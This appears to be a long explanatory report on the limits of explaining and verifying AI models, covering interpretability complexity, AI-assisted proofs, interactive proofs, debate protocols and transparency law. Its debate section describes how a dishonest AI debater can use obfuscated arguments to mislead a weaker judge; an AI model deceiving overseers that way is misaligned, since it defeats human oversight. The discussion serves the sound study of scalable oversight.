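Suppose a model takes three yes-no inputs and outputs the majority answer. "It follows the first input" is a simpler explanation, and it is right in six of the eight possible cases. It fails in the two cases where both other inputs differ from the first. The model and the explanation are too short as programs for their exact lengths to mean much, but the example shows the kind of error that the theorem guarantees in larger models.

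### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees at least one error but doesn't determine how many there are. Suppose a model answers "no" to every input except one random password of 300 bits. Any program for this model has to contain the password, so the model's complexity is almost certainly close to 300 bits or more. The explanation "it always answers no" is much shorter and is wrong for only one input in 2^300. By contrast, suppose a model reports whether an odd number of 300 switches are on. An explanation that overlooks one switch is about as long as the correct one but is wrong half the time.

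The theorem also doesn't show whether the errors matter. If the password makes a bank's computer pay out any sum, the explanation's only error is on the input an auditor most needs to know about. How often an explanation fails depends on which inputs occur in practice. If the three inputs of the majority model all agree 90% of the time, "it follows the first input" is wrong at most 10% of the time, not 25%.

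Rao also claims that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. His proof assumes that the error becomes significant as the model becomes much more complex than the explanation. The password model is a counterexample to this assumption if error means the share of inputs that the explanation gets wrong. Lengthening the password to a million bits makes the model far more complex than the explanation "it always answers no", but the explanation is then wrong even less often. Rao's claim holds for such models only if a single wrong answer counts as significant error.

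Rao has a stronger result for models with no structure. If someone picks a yes-no rule for n inputs at random, any much simpler explanation will almost certainly be wrong in at least a quarter of the 2^n cases. He states this for explanations of almost 2^n bits, which can't be right, because an explanation could list the correct answers for 60% of the cases, answer "no" to the rest, and be wrong only about 20% of the time. His proof does work for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits. But Shannon's counting argument implies that a structureless rule with more than a few dozen inputs is too large for anyone to build.

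The theorem rules out little when the model is compressible. If a network with a billion weights has learned only to add two numbers, a very short program computes the same function, so a short explanation of the network can be exact. The number of weights sets only an upper limit on complexity. GPT-2's weights take up about two billion bits, as much as 100,000 pages of plain text, but its behaviour may have a much shorter description.

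Chaitin's theorem about shortest programs applies here too, so nobody could prove that a given language model has no exact one-page description. A model that has memorised thousands of unrelated facts is still very unlikely to have such a description.

Rao also estimates how the length of an explanation grows with the number of inputs. If a model's output changes smoothly, an explanation can divide the range of each input into ten parts and record one output for each combination. Ten inputs give 10^10 combinations, and 20 give 10^20. But this is only one way to write an explanation, and a model that averages its inputs can be explained in one line. Real data tend to fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Rao's example is data with 1,000 measurements that vary in only about ten independent ways. The length then grows as it would for ten inputs.

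An explanation can also avoid error by covering less. Rao's definition requires an explanation to predict an output for every input, but many useful explanations cover only some inputs. "It answers yes whenever the first two inputs are yes" is short and true of the majority model because it makes no claim about the other cases. Explanations of single decisions are usually of this kind. Rao argues that explaining how a model behaves near one input can take far fewer bits than explaining the whole model. His proof works when "near" means so close that the output barely changes. For larger regions, he divides them into parts with different outputs but doesn't count the bits needed to record those outputs.

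### Finding an explanation can be hard

A short explanation may exist and still be hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes-no inputs and outputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A decision diagram is a flowchart like those used in symbolic model checking, except that the order of its questions can differ from path to path. A multilayer network has layers of ReLU units.

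They asked how hard it is to answer several questions about a model's decisions. Suppose the majority model receives yes, yes, no and answers yes. Flipping either of the first two inputs is the smallest change that would alter its answer. The first two inputs are the smallest set that guarantees the answer, since the third then makes no difference. If an observer knows only that the first input is yes, three of the four possible combinations of the other two give a yes.

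| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that does? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many combinations of the other inputs lead to a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

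A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that no setting of the switches lights the lamp, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the settings that light it. Specialists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

Linear models make some of these questions easy because each input has a fixed effect on the total. To find the fewest inputs that must be flipped to change the answer, an observer flips the input that moves the total furthest towards the threshold, then the next, until the answer changes. In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so she may have to try many combinations.

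The results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but only in the worst case. Difficulty here is also relative to the size of the model. A flowchart for multiplying large numbers would be far too big to draw, so an algorithm that answers some questions about it in time polynomial in its size is little use. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, which usually depends on what a person can understand.

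### Looking for circuits

Many researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small set of units responsible for some behaviour. Suppose an observer wants to remove all but at most 50 of a network's 1,000 units and still get the same output for one particular input. There are about 10^85 sets of 50 to choose from. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

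The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or if we accept a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues found that several related tasks, such as finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output, are also intractable in the worst case.

Some easier versions are still useful. For a single input, an observer can quickly find a circuit that gives the right output and includes at least one unit it can't do without. She can, for example, put the 1,000 units in a row and remove them from one end. If the output is right with all the units present and wrong with none, then at some point removing one more unit must change it from right to wrong. She can find such a point in about ten tries by repeatedly halving the range. But the circuit may also contain hundreds of units it doesn't need.

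The observer can also easily find units that respond strongly to every picture in one set, such as faces, and weakly to every picture in another. She runs the network on all the pictures and records each unit's activity. She can check whether a behaviour persists when any combination of units in a small group is removed, since a group of ten has only 1,024 subsets.

Adolfi and colleagues think their results explain why circuits often disappoint researchers. One well-known automatic method removes parts of a network one at a time, as long as the network's behaviour hardly changes. The method is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the intractable versions of the problem. It can find circuits that work on the inputs a researcher tested, but these circuits may contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

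As with protein folding, typical cases may be easy even though the worst cases are hard. Real networks may have structure that helps the search, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For the NP-complete versions, researchers could also try the programs that already solve large lamp-type problems. Researchers have begun working on ways to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees, for example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

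### A chip that students understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods of explanation on a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and other early computers. Engineering students learn how such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers. Another team had photographed the chip and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They then had the simulated chip start up three video games and studied it the way neuroscientists study brains.

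First they removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were needed for only one game. But each transistor performs a small part of a general operation such as addition and has no special connection with any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

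Other methods gave similarly mixed results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, though none of them directly controlled it. A statistical test for causes correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but for one game it did not detect that the accumulator also affects the registers. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors identified the chip's clock signal. None of the methods revealed the design that students learn.

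Jonas and Kording therefore had complete data and perfect predictions but no explanation. A short, true explanation of the chip existed, and their methods failed to find it, so failing to explain a neural network doesn't show that it has no explanation. Their experiment was also limited because they only watched games start. They suggested that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Neural network researchers can choose inputs that isolate one task in this way.

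### Does a trained network have a short description?

Engineers designed the processor in separate parts with definite jobs, but nobody designs the weights of a neural network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that there may be no compact description of how a trained network works. A network that recognises objects can have millions of weights, yet fewer than 100 lines of code can define it and how it learns. They concluded that people understand such a network best through its learning rule, architecture (how its units are arranged), training goal and training data.

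Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. For Go, nobody has found a short set of rules that plays well, though people have long written instructional books about it. Any short list leaves out many rules that would still improve a player's game. Systems that can do many things are probably even harder to compress, because much of their knowledge consists of separate facts. For instance, a person knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, but couldn't work this out from a general principle.

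The argument from separate facts is a good one. A telephone directory has no short equivalent either, although anyone can explain in a sentence how to look up a number. Similarly, researchers might be able to explain briefly how a network retrieves facts, but that explanation couldn't replace the network. Lillicrap and Kording also pointed to the enormous number of possible games of Go, which is weaker evidence because a large number of cases didn't make addition or protein folding hard to describe.

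Go also shows a weakness in using Kolmogorov complexity to measure understanding. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. The rules of Go, the training code and the starting number for its random choices together form a fairly short program that would, with enough computing, produce the finished network. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small, so Rao's theorem doesn't rule out an exact short description. But reading that program wouldn't explain to a player why the network ranks one move above another.

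Lillicrap and Kording accepted that researchers might one day find compact descriptions of trained networks, and some networks do have them. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe what all the units are doing at any moment. That network is linear, which makes it much simpler than a language model.

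### What researchers have explained so far

Optimists can point to evidence that training sometimes produces simpler networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. The network is like a child who has memorised a table of sums and then learns to carry. If large models often learn this way, researchers may find general methods inside them as well as stored facts. Researchers can also record, copy and alter every part of a network, which they can't do with a brain.

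So far, the best-measured successes are in small networks. Gross and colleagues explained networks that pick the largest of four numbers well enough to guarantee nearly all of the networks' accuracy, but Ladner and Althoff's proofs about GPT-2 covered only single layers.

Critics doubt that such results amount to an understanding of large models. Adolfi and colleagues report that different methods of finding circuits often disagree, and that the circuits often behave differently from the whole network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* is more hopeful but still calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have many interesting findings but little agreement on a general framework.

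The critics seem right that a short explanation cannot be true of a whole large model, though the optimists seem right that one can be true of some of its parts. A researcher who claims to have explained a certain share of a model's behaviour should state which inputs she tested and what counted as a match. A circuit that predicts a model's next word in 95% of ordinary sentences might fail on every sentence an attacker chose.

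### Models that explain themselves

Where a wrong decision could do serious harm, a developer could avoid these difficulties by using a model simple enough to be its own explanation. Suppose a lender gives an applicant three points for a steady job, two for having savings and two for never missing a payment, and approves a loan at five points. An applicant with only a steady job can see that savings would have been enough. Nobody has to look for an explanation or check whether it matches the model, and Rao's theorem doesn't apply because nothing has been left out.

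A linear model or a flowchart is not necessarily simple. A scorecard with 2,000 inputs is linear, and a computer can quickly find the smallest change that would alter its decision, but no applicant could take in the whole calculation. A clear scorecard can still be unfair, though the unfairness is easier to see and challenge.

The main drawback of a simple model may be lower accuracy. If it makes more mistakes, more people receive wrong decisions, even if the reasons are clear. A developer can measure the difference in accuracy by training a simple model and a complex one on the same data and testing both on new cases. If they do about equally well, the developer has a strong reason to use the simple one.

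That case is most convincing when the inputs are few and have plain meanings, such as income or blood pressure. In a medical scan, each input is the brightness of one pixel, and a list of weights for a million pixels wouldn't tell a patient why the model suspects a tumour. For open-ended tasks such as translation, nobody knows of a model that is simple enough to read and works nearly as well as a large network.

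## How much more can an observer know with AI's help?

An AI can be an observer as well as a system that people try to understand. Working alone, it is just a stronger observer, with the same physical and logical limits as a person. For example, it can't solve the halting problem or always predict its own answers. But it can also help a weaker observer by finding answers that she can check and couldn't have found herself.

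### More computing power adds little

Doubling an observer's computing power lets her add one on-off switch to an exhaustive search. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, the most for any model with a public estimate at the time. At one operation per state, that would be enough to check every state of a system with 88 switches. A hundred times as many operations would be enough for 95.

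The compute used to train Grok 4 would have to double about 310 times to reach 10^120 operations, Lloyd's limit on how many the universe could have performed so far. This would take about 155 years if training compute grew fourfold every year, but energy would run out long before then. Today's chips use roughly a trillionth of a joule per operation, so the Sun's entire output for a year would power about 10^46 operations, roughly one for each possible setting of 153 on-off switches.

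The physical limit is therefore too far away to be much of a guide to what AI can do in practice. AI systems have improved weather forecasts and protein predictions mainly by finding structure, which can help far more than extra hardware. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's AI found a new way to recover secret keys from HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that is not yet in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the number of "bits". A 128-bit attack takes about 2^128 steps, so halving the bits would save as much work as 64 doublings of computing power.

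In October 2026 AI may have found something more fundamental about the lamp problem. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT when each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n steps, but researchers have found methods that need only about 1.31^n in the worst case. With these methods, doubling the computing power lets an observer handle two or three more switches instead of one. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the base of the exponential, now 1.31, can't be brought arbitrarily close to 1. Their conjecture is called the exponential time hypothesis.

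The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October that one of their models had disproved the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions in subexponential time, meaning that its number of steps grows more slowly than any exponential. If it took 2^√n steps for n switches, for example, an observer who could handle 10,000 switches could handle about 200 more by doubling her computing power.

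The practical gain seems to be much smaller than that. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. If this second-hand figure is right, the observable universe could not store a problem that large.

OpenAI says it verified its proof with the proof checker Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker result than the paper, but one strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Neither version settles whether all NP problems can be solved in polynomial time. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. They had not reached a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof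 by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

If the proofs are correct, many specialists were wrong about the hypothesis for over 25 years. That would be a reason to be less confident in other unproved assumptions, including the assumption that ciphers are hard to break.

### Are some systems beyond any machine?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that some systems lack the structure a machine would need. They say that computers can only run mathematical models and that human intelligence depends on a complex system, the human brain and body. Complex systems, in their sense, have no fixed boundaries, and their parts keep changing how they interact. They believe nobody can model such a system well enough to reproduce what it does.

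A machine that learns from examples needs examples that represent the cases it will be used on. It can learn about dice because dice behave the same from one year to the next. But languages and economies change, so a sample of their past may be a poor guide to their future, and more computing power would not solve this problem.

Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity theory allows for machines far more capable than people. The essay is mainly a reply to the technologist Ramez Naam. Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself, and the copy would be just as intelligent.

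Gwern objects more generally that complexity theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in the worst case, but programs have done it for 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. People can also make a problem easier, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor to guide robots.

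Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates that the top chess program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws, the program would have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent".

A reader commented on *Complexity No Bar to AI* on LessWrong that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer. This is compatible with Gwern's argument, since a rule of thumb can be useful without setting a limit.

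Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines would never master human conversation now looks too strong. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a character. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The conversations were short, but they show that a machine can imitate a speaker without a model of the speaker's brain. AI weather models also make good forecasts even though the atmosphere is a complex system. Whether a model is good enough depends on what someone wants to know.

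Mathematics barely tests their view, because theorems don't change the way languages do. It is a better test of Gwern's, since finding proofs is hard in the worst case. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". If the result holds, it solves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

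The claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis also fits Gwern's argument. Gwern had listed several ways around complexity results, including the possibility that a widely believed conjecture is false, but ranked that among the least important in practice. The argument shows that complexity theory doesn't rule out very capable machines, but it doesn't show how capable they will become.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about data is stronger. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its detectors have microseconds to select which ones to keep. As Grosso and colleagues point out, no later analysis can recover what the detectors didn't record. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, so they can't repeat the experiment.

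AI can still save physicists a great deal of computing. Grosso and colleagues report that simulating one collision in detail takes one to ten seconds, and that a full analysis may need ten billion simulated collisions. At ten seconds each, these would take a single processor about 3,000 years. AI models can simulate collisions 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, but the results may look realistic and still be wrong, so physicists have to check them.

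### Checking by asking questions

As the lamp problem shows, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An AI that has found a setting that lights the lamp can name it. If the AI claims that *no* setting lights the lamp, it may have no short proof to show an observer, but she may still be able to check the claim by asking the AI questions.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, chooses at random whether to swap them, and asks him whether she did. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If he does answer correctly 20 times in a row, she can be confident that the balls differ, though she can't see the difference.

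This is an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover. The prover may lie, so the verifier has to ask questions the prover can't predict.

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets a verifier check a sum that is too long for her to add up. A small example shows how it works. Suppose the prover claims that

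g = x + 2xy

adds up to 4 over all the ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so he is right. They do their arithmetic modulo 101, which means that they start again from 0 after 100.

1. The prover adds up g over y only, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, 4x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4.
2. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say x = 5. At this value 4x is 20, so the prover must now show that g adds up to 20 over y when x is 5.
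3. He sends 5 + 10y, which is g with x set to 5. She checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 5 and 15, add up to 20.
4. She picks another random number, say y = 7, which makes 5 + 10y equal to 75. She calculates g(5, 7) herself, gets 5 + 70 = 75, and accepts the claim.

Now suppose he falsely claims that the total is 5. He can't send 4x, because it would fail the first check, so he might send 5x. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so at most one of her 101 possible choices would hide the lie. If she picks x = 5, he has to justify a value of 25, when the true value is 20. He could send 5 + 15y, which passes the next check, but at y = 7 it gives 110, which is 9 modulo 101. She catches him because her own calculation gives 75.

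He has two chances to escape, each with a probability of at most 1/101, so he succeeds less than 2% of the time. With n variables, each raised to a power of at most d, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, a false claim survives with probability at most

nd/p.

The verifier can make this as small as she likes by choosing a larger prime, but her choices must be unpredictable. If the prover knew she would pick x = 5, he could send 60x + 23, which passes the first check for his false total of 5 and has the true value, 20, at x = 5.

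To use this method on the lamp problem, the verifier turns each condition into a formula. For example, "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on" becomes

1 – (1 – x₁)x₂(1 – x₃),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Multiplying the formulas for all the conditions gives 1 for a setting that lights the lamp and 0 for any other. The sum over all 2^300 settings is therefore the number that light it, and the prover's claim is that this number is zero. With 1,200 conditions and a prime just above 2^300, the verifier can check the claim in 300 rounds, and a false one survives with a probability of less than one in 10^86.

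### What the prover has to do

In 1990 Adi Shamir used sum-check to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a verifier can check in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, by questioning a prover of unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP, and specialists believe it includes much harder ones too.

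An interactive proof saves the verifier work, but a real prover doesn't have unlimited power and must stay within the physical limits on computing. For the 300-switch lamp, the verifier could do her part on a laptop, but the prover has to add up about 10^90 terms unless he knows a shortcut.

Later protocols keep the prover's extra work manageable for computations that a computer can finish in practice. A company could use such a protocol to prove that a particular network produced a particular output. This would not prove that the output was true, because these protocols can only check formally stated claims, and the claim "This medicine is safe" does not come with a formula like g.

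### Mathematics written by AI

Checking a proof in Lean is a simpler case of verifying what someone else has found. The prover writes out every step, and a small program checks them all without further input from the prover. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, only some of them with Lean proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average.

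About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers have to check the rest themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error in one paper also affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

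Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about the proofs that Lean had not checked. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems. If specialists can't follow a proof and there is no Lean version, they have little reason to believe it beyond the model's record on other problems.

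People can still be misled about what a model has proved when there is a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

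Some open problems can be solved by finding an object, such as a number with certain properties, that a simple program could test. *FrontierMath Erdos* notes that the vast majority instead require a proof of a general statement, so it states each conjecture in Lean, which lets a computer check any proposed proof. As with a software specification, people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

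AI can also translate known proofs into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, with no unproved steps and only Lean's standard axioms. If such translation becomes routine, the share of results that nobody has checked may shrink.

OpenAI says its model has solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can't check OpenAI's claim.

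A correct proof also reveals little about how a model found it. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that a single agent had written nearly every manuscript after a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland regards such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can reproduce the results. Impagliazzo told AFP that the thinking behind a person's solution to a problem is often more valuable than the solution.

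### Debate between AI systems

Most claims that people care about are hard to state in Lean. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed checking them through debate. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person judges which has made the better case. If one says that a 500-page report supports its conclusion, the other only has to point to a page that contradicts that conclusion, and the judge can read that page.

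"AI Safety via Debate" proves that a polynomial-time judge can use debate to answer any question in PSPACE if both debaters argue optimally. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of an image of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing debaters chose the pixels.

Debate has also helped people. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI systems that had read a story debated questions about it in front of judges who hadn't. The human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without the debate. But the debaters could expose a false statement fairly easily by quoting the story, and many real disputes have no such text.

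Debate can fail when an argument has a flaw that neither side can find. Beth Barnes and Christiano described such obfuscated arguments in 2020. For example, suppose one debater claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime, meaning it has no factors except itself and 1. The other debater, who is honest, knows from a quick test that it isn't prime, but he doesn't know its factors. The first debater splits the possible factors into two halves and claims that neither half contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If he has to keep choosing a half until one candidate remains, he will almost certainly end up with a number that isn't a factor and will seem to have lost.

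In this example the judge could run the quick test himself, but for most claims no such test exists. He also can't reject every long argument in which the other side finds no flaw, because he would then reject sound arguments too.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first debater then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. The honest debater now only has to give estimates that the opponent can't improve on, instead of finding the flaw, and the work this takes is comparable to the opponent's.

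This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates barely affect the conclusion. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is not stable. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole proof has a 37% chance of being right. At 99.99% per step, the chance is 90%. The debaters would have to estimate the probability of each step far more accurately than people usually can.

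*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a debater claims that a circuit with a million gates gives a certain output, and writes down the value on every wire. If the output is wrong, at least one gate must have a value that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the other debater can point to it. The judge needs about 20 bits to identify the gate and three more to check its two inputs and its output. The judge avoids nearly all the work, but the other debater still has to find the faulty gate. Recalculating the circuit will reveal it, whereas a debater facing an obfuscated argument may have no practical way to find the flaw.

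## What can a transparency law require?

A regulator who questions an AI developer is in much the same position as a weak verifier questioning a powerful prover. The developer has the model and the training records, and usually understands both far better. Transparency laws try to reduce this advantage by making companies disclose information to regulators, customers or the public. No company could obey a law that demanded complete knowledge of a large neural network, but a law can demand much less. The duties fall into five kinds.

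| Duty | Example | Do the limits on knowledge apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose facts about development | Publish a summary of the training data | No, because the developer can record these facts |
| Document tests | Report how accurate the system was | Only to what the results say about untested cases |
| Explain one decision | Tell an applicant why she didn't get a loan | Rarely, though some questions about a decision are intractable |
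| Give auditors access | Let an inspector run the model and read its weights | Not to the access itself, only to what the auditor can find |
| Guarantee behaviour | Ensure that a model never gives dangerous advice | Often, unless someone can define the behaviour and prove or enforce it |

### What the EU's AI Act demands

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Many of its rules cover high-risk systems, which include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

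In Article 13, the word "complete" describes the instructions that come with the system. They must state the system's purpose, how accurate it was in tests, and any "known or foreseeable" circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "Where applicable", they must also describe technical features that help explain the output. A developer therefore has to report what it knows or could have foreseen, which is much less than everything the system might do.

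*Article 53*, also in the European Commission's text, covers general-purpose models such as large language models. Developers must document how they trained and tested the model, and give that documentation to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding" of what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data. A summary is more useful to most people than the data, since reading a trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years.

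Developers who publish a model's weights under an open licence don't have to provide the documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risks. This exemption is odd if the documentation is meant to help people understand the model, because the weights alone reveal little about how the developer tested it or where it fails.

Article 86 in the same European Commission text gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation has to explain what part the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". It doesn't have to explain how the system would treat anyone else.

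These duties start at different times, partly because the EU amended the Act in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, delays in writing technical standards contributed to the decision to postpone the high-risk rules. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

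The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists no exception for it, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the rules that determine which of these systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right may have little effect before then.

### State laws in the US

American states have mostly imposed duties to disclose, notify and audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. So a developer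 that tested a model carefully but missed a danger has not broken this rule. Another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York City has a narrower rule for employers that use automated hiring tools. An independent auditor must compare how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor can make this comparison by counting outcomes, without knowing how the tool works.

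Since 2020, Illinois has required employers who use AI to assess video interviews to tell applicants beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates. A general account of how the AI works is enough. Since 2026, employers in Illinois have also had to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

None of these American or European provisions demands complete understanding of a system.

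### The customer who couldn't get a €10 phone contract

European judges have specified what an explanation must contain in more detail than legislators have. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile operator that refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

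Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it provided, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had rated her not creditworthy. The company argued that it didn't have to disclose more because the rest was a trade secret.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted her to see other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the formula was the real one.

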